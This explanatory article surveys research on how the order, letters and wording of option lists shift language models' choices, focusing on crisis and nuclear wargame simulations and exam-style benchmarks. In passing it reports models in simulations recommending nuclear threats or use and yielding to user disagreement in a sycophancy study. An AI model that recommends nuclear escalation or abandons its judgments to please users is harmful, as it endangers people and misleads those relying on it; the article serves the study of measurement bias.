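# Order, label and wording effects when language models choose from lists of strategic actions

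## How a language model picks from a list of actions

Order, label and wording effects are changes in a language model's choice caused by how a list of options is presented, when the options themselves stay the same. A language model is a program that continues text, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers now use these models in crisis simulations, where they describe a confrontation between states in the prompt, give the model the role of a leader or adviser, and ask for its next move. Often the model has to choose from an action list, a fixed set of moves in the prompt that commonly runs from diplomacy or inaction up to nuclear attack. The researchers count the choices and report them as the model's readiness to escalate, so if the list's order, labels or wording change the choices, they can also change the finding.

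Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models how far a state should go in 76 crisis scenarios, with five possible answers, slightly reworded here:

- A. No escalation
- B. Threaten conventional force
- C. Use conventional force
- D. Threaten nuclear force
- E. Use nuclear force

The letter is the option's label, and the words after it are its content. The options are listed here from mild to severe for readability. On every run, the models saw the five contents in a newly randomized order, one of 120 possible orders.

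### From the list to a letter

A model handles text in units called tokens: words, fragments of words, punctuation marks, single letters. After the last token of the prompt it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, write the rule as

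probability of token i = exp(uᵢ/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

where uᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters. Near zero, the token with the highest logit wins every time. High temperatures flatten the differences.

If the prompt ends with "My choice is option", the next token should be a letter from A to E, and the model's "decision" is a draw from the probabilities of those five tokens. As an invented example, suppose the logits are 2.0 for A, 2.3 for B, 1.0 for C, 1.8 for D and −1.0 for E, ignoring every other token. At temperature 1, the model answers B, the conventional threat, 38 percent of the time, A 28 percent, D 23 percent, C 10 percent and E 1 percent. Near temperature zero, it almost always answers B.

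The option letters do not always receive all the probability. When Buchanan and Foster had models choose between investments, Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, gave about a quarter of it to tokens that were not among the options. Researchers who read the probabilities directly can drop those tokens and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one, as Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner did in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023). When a company hides the probabilities, researchers ask the same question many times and count the answers.

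Some lists require a different kind of answer. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), the label is a number, from 0 for "Pass" to 10 for "Nuclear launch". Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, showed the models only verbal descriptions. When a model answers with an action's name, it usually has to produce several tokens in sequence, so the words of the name are part of the output as well as the prompt. Decision models also choose from a supplied list, but they directly return a choice or a probability for each option. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, tested ten of these models, and all lost accuracy when the order of the options changed.

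### Position, label and wording

Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list, such as first or last. A model with a strong bias toward the first option seems peaceful when that option is "No escalation". If the list is reversed so that nuclear use comes first, the same bias leads the model to choose nuclear use. *One Bias After Another* (2026) also reports position bias in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and warns that training could pass the bias on to the language model.

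Label bias is a tendency to choose whatever carries a certain label, such as A. Some papers call it token bias, since the letter is itself a token with its own score. Swapping only the letters A and D, while the five lines stay in place, isolates this bias. A model biased toward A then chooses the threat of nuclear force, which was labeled D before the swap.

In an ordinary list, the first option is always labelled A, so a model's bias toward a position is mixed with its bias toward a letter. Selection bias is the term for the two together when they haven't been separated. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) separated them using exam questions and attributed more of the bias to the letters than to the positions. Experimenters directly observe order sensitivity, which is how much a model's choices change when the same options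 appear in a different order.

A modest bias can strongly affect the choice when the options' logits are close. The table reuses the invented logits and adds 0.6 to whichever option is listed first, under the letter A.

| Option | Logit from content | No bias | "No escalation" first | "Threaten nuclear force" first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No escalation | 2.0 | 28% | 41% | 23% |
| Threaten conventional force | 2.3 | 38% | 31% | 32% |
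| Use conventional force | 1.0 | 10% | 8% | 9% |
| Threaten nuclear force | 1.8 | 23% | 19% | 35% |
| Use nuclear force | −1.0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Without the bias, the most likely answer is a conventional threat. The bias changes it to restraint in the first order and to a nuclear threat in the second. The two nuclear options together take 20 percent of the answers in the first order and 36 percent in the second, although the content scores are the same. Use of nuclear force has too low a content score for a bias of this size to matter much. Even at the top of the list, its share would rise only from 1.4 to 2.5 percent.

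Real models show something like this pattern. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between two investment portfolios that were identical except for their letter labels and positions. An unbiased model would choose each equally often, but nine of the twelve chose one option more than 95 percent of the time on average. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, all twelve ranked it above the other every time, once the experimenters had averaged out the effect of position. So the bias decides the choice when the options are equal or nearly equal, but mostly does not when one is plainly better. According to *Bits or permutations?* (2026), Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had made a similar conjecture about exam questions, that order matters when a model is unsure between its top two or three answers.

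Designers of crisis lists want hard choices. The reviewers of Jensen and colleagues' scenarios checked that each one was ambiguous enough to test judgment. A scenario that passes this check is more likely to have two or three closely matched options, so a small bias toward the first one listed can change the answer.

A wording effect is a change in choice that comes from renaming an action while its stated consequences stay the same. Suppose a list describes one option as air strikes on two bases, with about 200 dead. The option could have a blunt name, "Bomb the bases", or a soft one, "Kinetic response". If the model picks it more often under the soft name, that is a wording effect. The description has to stay fixed because "Kinetic response" alone might suggest a smaller operation, and the model would then be choosing a different action. Survey research offers a precedent for separating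 order effects from wording effects. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) measures the effect of answer order separately from the effect of swapping "allow" for "forbid".

Labels can also carry meaning. On a numbered escalation ladder, which ranks actions from least to most severe, the label 10 indicates an action's severity as well as its position. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* the number also affects the payoffs, because a player whose level exceeds the opponent's gains 5 percent of the contested resource for each level of difference. An experimenter cannot shuffle those numbers to test for label bias without changing what the actions do.

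### When the model writes before it answers

So far this section has described a model that answers immediately, but many simulations have it write out its reasoning first. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) asked for up to 250 words of private reasoning before the chosen actions. Payne had each model assess the situation and forecast the opponent's move before it chose.

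The model computes its answer from text that now includes that reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "a conventional threat is the best course", the matching letter should have nearly all the probability, and a small bias toward A should make little difference. But the list may already have influenced which options the model discussed first and which it never mentioned.

It is unclear whether reasoning helps. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the letter with the highest first-token probability to the answer the model then wrote. On opinion questions, the two disagreed 66 percent of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13 percent for the largest, and in five of six models the written answers changed less when the options were reordered. That is a good reason to read the written answer and not just the first token, though a model can write an answer without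 deliberating. Zheng and colleagues told an early ChatGPT model to think step by step and saw little change in its selection bias.

Newer results are mixed on whether reasoning reduces bias. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), the position of the relevant document in a long prompt affected reasoning models' performance less than that of other models, but the experiment tested the placement of documents rather than options. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models for cognitive biases, a broader category than position bias, and varied the limit on reasoning from zero to 8,192 tokens for the reasoning models among them. More reasoning did not reliably reduce bias, and no reasoning model was less biased than its non-reasoning counterpart. None of these experiments used a list of crisis moves, so a simulation that makes its models reason first still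 needs its own test for order effects.

### The missing answer key

On an exam, selection bias changes a model's score. When Zheng and colleagues moved every correct answer to the letter A, one early model's score rose from 53 to 68 percent, and when they moved every correct answer to D, it fell to 41 percent. The questions and correct answers were the same, so the difference had to come from the presentation. *Bits or permutations?* cites work by Tamba in which position bias was statistically detectable only for models scoring roughly 60 to 95 percent. Models that score close to 100 percent make too few errors for a pattern to appear. A near-perfect exam score is therefore weak evidence about how the same model chooses from a list where it has no clear favourite.

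A choice of action in a crisis has no correct answer to check it against. Buchanan and Foster write that when aims conflict, the tradeoff is a matter of preference that analysis cannot settle. Jensen and colleagues supplied no correct answers for their scenarios, partly because experts can disagree sharply. If a model threatens nuclear force in 35 percent of its answers, the reason may be the weight it gives to deterrence or the position of that option in the list. The percentage alone doesn't show which, so a bias can be mistaken for a strategic preference.

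A similar problem arose when researchers put opinion survey questions to models and read the answers as a sign of whose views the models represented. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models and found a substantial bias toward the letter A. They note that reversing the two answers to the question about sex could change the population GPT-2 seemed to represent from male to female. When they averaged over different orders, the answers moved closer to an even spread across the options, most clearly in models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers shouldn't be applied to current ones. A model's choices from a list of crisis actions are just as easy to misinterpret in this way.

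An experimenter without an answer key can still compare a model's answers with each other. Some of Liu and colleagues' measures need a known right answer, such as the share of questions a model gets right in every order, but the flip rate needs only the share of cases in which reordering the options changes the action chosen. Jensen and colleagues apply the same idea when they count a pattern as a model's tendency only if it persists across repetition and reordering. Their eight models gave the same answer in all five runs on 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Each run also used a new order, so that figure reflects both chance and order sensitivity.

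Published findings rely heavily on choices of this kind. Rivera and colleagues calculated escalation scores from the severity of the actions their models chose, and warned that details of the prompt probably affected the models' behaviour. Payne describes differences between models as strategic "personality". Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), written for a general audience, reports that models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8 and 23 percent of the time, depending on the model. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options behind those rates, so no action had a fixed advantage from its position, as one could in a simulation that always lists its actions in the same order.

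Giving models a list at all may also affect what they choose. In Payne's study, tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of simulations. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, contrast this with their own wargame, where models wrote their moves freely and kept finding ways out of the crisis. That changed when one side received an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its terms. Their game had no menu and also left goals open, unlike Payne's, and with only a few runs they could not tell which difference mattered.

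As of December 2026, the leading public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, but most of the evidence on order, labels and wording is about earlier models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5.2.

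## Telling a preference for a letter from a preference for a position

Since A normally labels the first line, reordering the actions doesn't separate a preference for the letter from a preference for the position. In an invented example, two models choose between "Offer talks" and "Blockade the port", and neither has a preference between the actions themselves. One always picks the letter A and the other always picks the first line, so both choose the same action in either order.

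| First line | Second line | Always picks A | Always picks the first line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Offer talks | B. Blockade the port | Talks | Talks |
| A. Blockade the port | B. Offer talks | Blockade | Blockade |
| B. Offer talks | A. Blockade the port | Blockade | Talks |
| B. Blockade the port | A. Offer talks | Talks | Blockade |

The models agree in the first two rows, even though the actions have changed places. They disagree only in the last two, where the letters are out of order. Shuffling the labels like this is one way to separate the two biases. The other is to remove the labels and have the model answer with the words of the action. The model then cannot favor the letter A, so any remaining unevenness should come from position.

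Anyone who builds an action list needs to know whether the bias comes from the letters or from position. If it comes from the letters, the designer can drop them and ask for the action's name. That won't help with a position bias, which requires varying the order.

### The exam experiments of 2023

Zheng and colleagues tried both methods on 20 models, from the Llama, Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon families plus gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model. They used three sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU, which covers 57 subjects; ARC-Challenge, which covers school science; and CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question instead of four. All of these models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of the size of the bias today.

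The researchers first left the letters in order and moved the correct answers. In this test, llama-30B, the early model mentioned above, scored between 41 and 68 percent on MMLU, depending on where the correct answers were. gpt-3.5-turbo did best with the correct answers at C, where its score rose from 67.2 to 74.2 percent. The instruction-tuned version of Falcon 40B did best with them at D, where its score rose from 51.5 to 69.1 percent.

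Their measure of selection bias is the standard deviation, in percentage points, of the model's recall across the letters. Recall for a letter is the share of questions the model got right among those whose correct answer carried that letter. The measure is zero if the model finds the correct answer equally often under every letter. When they moved all the correct answers to A, B, C and D in turn, llama-30B scored 68.2, 54.1, 50.1 and 41.2 percent, which gives a standard deviation of 9.7. On the original questions, where each letter marks the correct answer to a different set of questions, they reported 8.5.

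Recall avoids a problem with the simpler method of counting how often a model picks each letter. If an exam has more correct answers at C, even an unbiased model will pick C more often.

The table gives the results for gpt-3.5-turbo, with the standard deviation of recalls first and the share of correct answers in brackets.

| Version of the prompt | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D in order | 5.5 (67.2%) | 3.3 (84.3%) |
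| Letters shuffled | 5.1 (63.9%) | 3.7 (80.3%) |
| Letters removed | 1.0 (66.7%) | 0.6 (84.9%) |
| Lower-case letters | 6.8 (67.0%) | 2.1 (83.1%) |
| Numbers from 1 to 4 | 3.8 (65.8%) | 2.1 (82.3%) |
| Capital letters in brackets | 8.1 (66.5%) | 4.0 (82.4%) |
| Instruction to treat the options fairly | 6.1 (66.3%) | 3.9 (84.2%) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.5 (66.8%) | 3.4 (84.5%) |

Once the letters are shuffled, B can appear on any line. If the model had only favoured a certain line, that preference would have spread across all the letters, and the deviation should have dropped towards zero. On MMLU it fell only from 5.5 to 5.1, whereas removing the letters cut it to 1.0. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the model gives some letters extra probability before the content of the options has any effect, and that this accounts for more of the bias than position does. Across all 20 models,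 removing the letters lowered the deviation by an average of 6.4 points on MMLU, 5.1 on ARC-Challenge and 6.2 on CommonsenseQA.

Changing the style of the labels did much less. Numbers gave a lower deviation than capital letters on both tests, but only by one or two points and in a single old model, so the result is only mildly encouraging for numbered action lists. Putting the letters in brackets made the bias worse, as did telling the model that the options were in random order and that it should consider them without bias.

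The small effect of step-by-step reasoning may not hold for newer models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* reports that adding "Let's think step by step" to multiple-choice prompts significantly reduced the bias of almost every model.

### Problems with blaming the letter

Before these experiments, the usual explanation was the option's position. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had found that GPT-4 and InstructGPT changed their answers when the options moved. Peiyi Wang and colleagues, in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023), had found that GPT-4 tended to favour the response from "Assistant 1" when it judged two responses. Zheng and colleagues pointed out that "Assistant 1" carries the number 1 and comes first, so the preference could come from the label or the position. They made a similar objection to Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, who had not tested the effect of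 the letters.

But their own results include models that don't fit the letter explanation well. When they removed the letters, the deviation of llama-2-13B rose from 7.5 to 9.6 on MMLU and from 6.0 to 11.5 on ARC-Challenge, but fell from 10.2 to 5.8 on CommonsenseQA. The 70B version of Llama 2 showed the same pattern with smaller changes. A possible explanation, which Zheng and colleagues also suggest, is that a letter bias and a position bias were partly cancelling each other. For example, a model might favour the letter A but tend to avoid the first line, so removing the letters would expose its bias against the first line. If so, a model can look nearly unbiased on an ordinary list and still have two sizeable biases.

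Two models from the same family, trained on the same data, also differed. On MMLU, removing the letters cut the deviation of llama-13B from 17.4 to 2.6, but that of llama-30B only from 8.5 to 7.0. So most of llama-13B's bias seems to come from the letters, while most of llama-30B's remains without them.

Removing the letters also changes how the model answers. With letters, the researchers took the most probable letter as an open model's answer. Without letters, they had to compare the probabilities of the options' full texts, adjusted for length, and gpt-3.5-turbo had to write out the whole option. This change could account for some of the drop in bias, even if seeing the letters doesn't bias the model.

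*When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) kept the prompt the same, letters included, and compared choosing the answer by the most probable letter with choosing it by the most probable option text. Choosing by text gave less bias. This suggests that at least part of the bias arises when the model has to answer with a letter, and that seeing letters beside the options matters less. That is compatible with Zheng and colleagues' explanation, which concerns the probability of the letters as answers. The result also suggests that asking for the action's name in a crisis simulation could reduce label bias even if the list keeps its letters, though none of these studies tested this with an action list.

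Alzahrani and colleagues repeated the shuffling test on 11 models and called it inconclusive as evidence against position bias, because the change in deviation varied so much between models. They then replaced the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order, including § and a Cyrillic letter. In one version they shuffled only the symbols, and in another only the texts. The models still favoured particular symbols, but the amount of bias changed unpredictably, and the researchers could not work out how much came from the symbols and how much from their positions.

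Every model became less accurate with the rare symbols, and most became more biased, so unfamiliar labels are a poor neutral baseline. Shuffled letters may have the same problem, since a list that starts with D is unusual, and gpt-3.5-turbo lost three to four points of accuracy on such lists.

### What a single bias score can hide

The standard deviation of recalls needs correct answers, which a list of crisis actions doesn't have. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) analyses a related measure that doesn't need them. The model answers each question once in every rotation of its options, so that each option appears once under each letter. The measure is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers. It works without correct answers because the rotations spread every option, right or wrong, evenly over the letters.

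If a model picks the same option in every rotation, its answers land once on each letter and add nothing to the unevenness. Only the questions on which its choice changes can make the shares uneven. The measure is therefore exactly

standard deviation of letter shares = flip rate × positional skew

Here, a question counts towards the flip rate if the model's choice changes in at least one rotation. The positional skew is the standard deviation of the letter shares, calculated only from those questions.

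Suppose two models each choose from four options. Model X changes its choice on 40 percent of questions, and on those questions 40 percent of its answers are A and 20 percent go to each other letter. Model Y changes its choice on only 8 percent of questions, but on those it always answers A. Overall, both models answer A 31 percent of the time and B, C and D 23 percent of the time each, so both have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. A designer would worry about them for different reasons. Model X lacks a firm choice on many questions and favours A only mildly, while model Y has a firm choice on nearly every question and always picks A on the rest.

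Zheng and colleagues' measure divides in a similar way if each question appears in every rotation. A fall in the score, such as the one from 5.5 to 1.0, could mean that the model changed its answers less often or that it leaned less strongly when it did change them.

Ok and colleagues tested 41 versions of open models on 12 benchmarks. On the questions where a model's choice changed, its answers leaned towards the letters for which the researchers had separately estimated a preference. But these estimates can't distinguish a preference for A from a preference for the first line, because A is on the first line in every rotation. Zheng and colleagues' correction method has the same limitation, and they acknowledge that the preference it estimates and removes includes both biases.

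### A letter bias in strategic games

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) uses a task closer to crisis decisions than exam questions are. Three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, play a repeated game in which both players choose action A or action B at the same time in each round. Each opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model isn't told. The prompt gives the points for all four combinations and the moves so far, and asks for a single letter.

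In the sample prompt, action B earns the model 9.6 points if the opponent plays A and 7.9 if the opponent plays B. Action A earns 4.2 or 4.4, so B is better whatever the opponent does. In other games, the better action depends on how often the opponent plays A. The researchers drew the points at random, so A and B should be the better choice about equally often.

To test whether a model acts on what it has learned about its opponent, the researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical model that estimates the opponent's strategy from the language model's internal activity. They treated this estimate as the model's belief and calculated the best response to it. When the best response was action A, the model often gave it a probability above 0.9. When it was action B, the probability was substantially lower and varied widely between games, even when the belief clearly favoured B. The researchers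 show these probabilities in a histogram of 1,000 games but give no average for the extra probability on A.

They then reversed the order of the actions so that B came first. If the models had favoured the first action, the extra probability should have moved to B. It stayed on A, so they describe the effect as a bias towards a letter. This is a cleaner test than shuffling four letters on an exam because it involves only two options and one reversal.

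Sobotka and colleagues also renamed the actions Z and Y, which hardly changed how well the models inferred the opponent's strategy or type. They don't report which action the models chose under those labels, so it is unknown whether the lean towards A would disappear without the letter A, or whether the models would lean towards Z or Y instead.

The bias shrank when the researchers stated the internal belief in the prompt, telling the model how likely the opponent was to play each action. The probabilities became more balanced between the letters, and the model gave B more weight when B was the best response. Stating the belief also removed much of the bias when the order was reversed. This is probably because an explicit forecast makes one action look clearly better, so the letter has less influence on the choice. However, stating the belief didn't consistently earn the models more points,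 so reducing the letter bias didn't always improve their choices.

Crisis simulations that ask the model to forecast the opponent's move before it decides, as Payne's does, may get some of this benefit. But the model produces that forecast itself, and Sobotka and colleagues found that the beliefs models stated were usually less accurate than the ones the probe recovered.

The researchers also tested three commercial models. GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without reasoning first, leaned towards B. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned before they answered and showed little letter bias. In its reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated its beliefs about the opponent's strategy, much as the researchers had done in the prompts for the open models. B was also the second action, and the researchers report no results for GPT-5.4 mini with the order reversed, so its lean could be towards the letter or towards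 the last place in the list.

An earlier study of two-player games, *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (2024), diagnosed a positional bias instead. Changing the order of the action labels changed how often models chose each one, and Llama-3-8B tended to choose A when A came first. Position must have played some part, because a pure letter bias wouldn't respond to a change of order. But the preference for A in the usual order could just as well be a preference for the letter. In Llama 3.1 70B, a larger and slightly later model from the same developer, the bias followed the letter.

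### Different models have different favourites

The direction of the bias also varies. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) tested models on 899 questions from Chilean teacher exams. For a subset of the models, they ran each question four times, swapping the correct answer into each position in turn and leaving the other two options in place. Some models did worse when the correct answer was D.

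This finding is closer to Zheng and colleagues' results than Lelièvre and colleagues suggest. They present it as contrary to those results, which they read as showing a preference for A. Of the six models for which Zheng and colleagues list scores with the answers moved, five also lost points when the correct answer was D, and only two scored above their original result when it was A. D was always the last option in the teaching test, so the test can't show whether the models avoided the letter or the last position, as Lelièvre and colleagues acknowledge.

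Even closely related models can differ in which option they favor. In tests by Alzahrani and colleagues, the base 7B version of Llama 2 scored 66 percent on MMLU when all the correct answers were at A, compared with 42 percent on the original questions. The 7B chat version scored only 31 percent with the answers at A, and did best with them at B, scoring 69 percent. Both 13B versions did best with the answers at C.

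The length of the list may matter too. *SCOPE* (2025) reports that with four options, the ChatGPT and Llama models tended to choose the first most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to choose the last. With five options, GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to choose the fourth or the last. Action lists in crisis simulations can be much longer, and these results are no reason to expect that a bias found with four options will hold for ten.

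Preferences are more stable within a single model. Zheng and colleagues found that each model tended to favour similar letters across subjects, as long as the prompt format stayed the same. Adding five worked examples to the prompt switched llama-30B from avoiding C to favouring it. A designer can't assume that a new model will share an older one's preference for A, or that the preference comes from the letter and will disappear if the letters are removed. The designer has to test both on the model and prompt format that the simulation will use.

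## How strong order effects are in recent models

On ordinary exam questions, the strongest recent models are much less sensitive to option order than the models of 2023 were. But some 2026 models still change many of their answers when the options are reordered, especially when several options are hard to tell apart, and these changes add up over a series of choices.

### Exam scores

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* uses newer models to repeat an experiment described above, in which every correct answer moves to the same place in the list. It measures the gap between a model's best and worst scores across the four places. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, that gap was 27 points for llama-30B. The table shows the gap for six newer models on MMLU, with extended reasoning switched off.

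| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, after five examples | "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

The paper attributes much of the improvement to model size, but the results for direct answers only weakly support that. The 235B version of Qwen3 has almost twice the gap of the 8B version, and DeepSeek-V4 has a larger gap than its smaller predecessor. Written reasoning helps more consistently, though not for GPT-5.2, whose gap rose to 8.1 points when the prompt combined step-by-step reasoning with five worked examples. GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points with Chinese questions and step-by-step reasoning, so a small gap in English may not hold for a translated crisis prompt.

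A small average effect can also hide changes in individual answers. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports a test of social bias in which one of three options was "unknown". The model chose "unknown" 92.6 percent of the time when it came first and about 95 percent of the time in the other two positions. Using one fixed order instead of all three rotations changed the overall rate by 0.21 percentage points. Yet on 7.8 percent of the questions, changing only the order made the model switch between abstaining by choosing "unknown" and giving an answer. On a list of crisis actions, the equivalent would be switching between doing nothing and acting.

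### Reasoning models

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* describes models with extended reasoning as nearly immune to position bias. For multiple-choice questions, that conclusion is based on two DeepSeek models, and DeepSeek-V4 had little bias left to remove after the step-by-step instruction.

According to a summary on the website NeuronFeed, however, *More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) found that longer reasoning went with more position bias in 12 of 13 model configurations tested on exam questions. This held even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, although the correlations were modest (0.11 to 0.41). The full-size DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.019 on the study's bias measure overall, but 0.071 in the quarter of cases with the longest reasoning.

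Models probably reason longest about hard questions, where a small bias is most likely to affect the answer, so longer reasoning may not itself cause the bias. To test this, the researchers cut off the reasoning at various points and let the model continue. The later the cut, the more often the continuation shifted to an option in the model's preferred position. For R1-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, the rate rose from 16 to 32 percent. This suggests that the reasoning itself contributes to the bias, at least in that model.

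Order effects also look stronger on questions of preference. When Buchanan and Foster had four small models explain their reasoning before choosing an investment, the estimated position bias moved further from zero in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B it went from 0.17 to 2.63, and for Qwen3 8B it changed direction, from 0.31 to −1.14. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested reasoning models as judges of other models' answers. These judges consistently favoured the last option, and changes of order affected them much less on factual questions than on questions about which answer people prefer. Choosing a move in a crisis is closer to a preference question, so exam results probably understate the order effects to expect there.

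### No general preference for the first option

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) provides good evidence that designers cannot reliably predict which actions a fixed list will help by assuming that models generally favour early options. The study tested how eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google respond when a user disagrees with them. Each model judged whether the narrator of a short story had acted wrongly or acceptably. It then saw its answer again, sometimes followed by an objection, and gave a final verdict.

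The request for that verdict came in three formats: a free reply ending in a fixed line, a yes/no question, and a choice between two lettered verdicts. The researchers used both orders of the answers in every format, which let them measure the effect of order separately. Of the 90 combinations they checked, 70 showed no clear effect. Most of the other 20 came from gpt-5-mini, which ran with little or no reasoning:

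- In the free reply, it moved by up to 15.8 points toward the verdict listed first.
- In the yes/no format, it moved by up to 23.3 points toward the answer listed last.
- With lettered verdicts, it moved by up to 12.9 points toward the one listed last.

Swapping the letters between the verdicts had no effect. The same model, judging the same stories, can favour the first option or the last, depending on how the prompt asks for the answer. Someone who tests a list of crisis actions with a free reply and then switches to a lettered answer could reverse the bias without noticing. Averaging over several formats would also hide much of the bias.

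Huang and Zhang found no order effects in GPT-6 Astra, the newest general-purpose model in these tests, whose reasoning can't be switched off. The model changed its original answer in only 2 of 24,000 replays, though, which left little room for order to make a difference. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how the model would choose between closely matched actions when it has no earlier answer to keep.

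Order effects also differ between recent models. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), three models tried to answer 400 legal questions by seeing only the answer options. GPT-5.6 chose each of the four positions almost equally often and got about half the answers right wherever the correct option was. A Claude Sonnet model spread its choices much less evenly.

### Ten decision models

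Liu and colleagues ran the broadest recent test of order sensitivity, on ten decision models, which answer in a single pass without writing any reasoning. Eight were open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters. The other two were commercial services, Jev from TypeSafe AI and OpenAI's Decisions API.

The researchers asked each question in as many orders as it had options, arranged so that every option took every place once. A model's average accuracy is its mean score over those orders, and its worst-case accuracy is the share of questions it got right in all of them. Their main measure, accuracy retention, is the second divided by the first:

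accuracy retention = worst-case accuracy ÷ average accuracy

On MMLU-Pro, an exam with up to ten options per question, the 27B model Mammoth averaged 77.3 percent and answered 66.9 percent of questions correctly in every order, so it retained 87 percent of its average accuracy. OpenAI's service averaged 56.2 percent and answered 35.1 percent correctly in every order, so it retained 62 percent. The lowest retention on this exam was 36 percent.

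The researchers' pairwise flip rate, the chance that two of the orders produce different answers, is the more useful figure for a crisis list. On MMLU-Pro it was 11 percent for Mammoth and 38 percent for OpenAI's service. This rate is usually lower than the share of questions whose answer changes in at least one order, so the two shouldn't be compared directly.

Larger models did somewhat better. The gap between average and worst-case accuracy on MMLU-Pro was only about 3 points smaller for Mammoth than for d3-nano, which has 2.2 billion parameters. The improvement looks larger in the pairwise flip rate, which fell from 9.1 to 4.1 percent when averaged over all seven datasets. But two models of almost the same size, Kev 4B and d3-mini 4.5B, had rates of 17.7 and 5.9 percent, so size is a poor guide to how sensitive a particular model will be. These models also differ in their training, so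 the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

### Longer lists

To test the effect of list length, Liu and colleagues had the models identify the user's intent in the same 200 voice-assistant requests, choosing from lists of 4 to 60 intents. Each longer list contained all the options of the shorter ones. The table shows the accuracy drop in points, which is average accuracy minus worst-case accuracy.

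| Model | 4 options | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammoth 27B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| d3-nano 2.2B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| Jev | 0.9 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 9.6 | 12.3 |
| Kev 4B | 2.9 | 8.7 | 11.8 | 21.5 | 27.7 |
| OpenAI Decisions API | 1.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 28.6 | 33.5 |

On another dataset, the drop for OpenAI's service rose from 2.1 points with 4 options to 47.8 points with 151.

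Part of this growth comes from the measure, which requires the model to answer a question correctly in as many orders as the question has options. If each order independently had a 1 percent chance of producing a mistake, the model would get 96 percent of 4-option questions right in all 4 orders, but only 55 percent of 60-option questions right in all 60. The pairwise flip rate, which measures how often two orders give different answers, avoids this problem and indicates a much weaker order effect for long lists. With 151 options, it was 13.5 percent for OpenAI's service and 5.4 percent for Jev. Both rates were higher on MMLU-Pro, which has only ten options per question but harder questions.

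This also helps explain an apparently contrary result in *JevCascade* (Li and Chen, 2026). Reordering a list of 150 options changed fewer than 6 percent of the answers of kev-0.8B, a small decision model. Order mattered far more on a list of the 15 answers the model rated most plausible, where putting the correct option first lowered accuracy from 62.2 to 42.6 percent. With 15 randomly chosen options, the same change lowered accuracy only from 86.2 to 83.2 percent.

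Extra options therefore seem to matter mainly when they are close rivals. For a crisis list, this suggests that merging near-duplicates such as "Impose trade restrictions" and "Impose economic sanctions" could help more than removing actions the model would never choose.

### Several choices in a row

Liu and colleagues also tested the models on Mind2Web, a set of tasks on websites. At each step, the model had to choose the right page element, such as a button or a search box, from ten options. The researchers looked at 190 tasks with at least five steps and counted a model as successful at a step only if all its choices up to that point were correct.

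Mammoth, the most robust model in the other tests, retained 88.8 percent of its average success at step 1 and 53.8 percent by step 5, counting only success that held up in all ten orders. Eight of the ten models retained less than half. These percentages are shares of each model's average success, not of all tasks. Mammoth completed only 14 percent of the 300 tasks on average.

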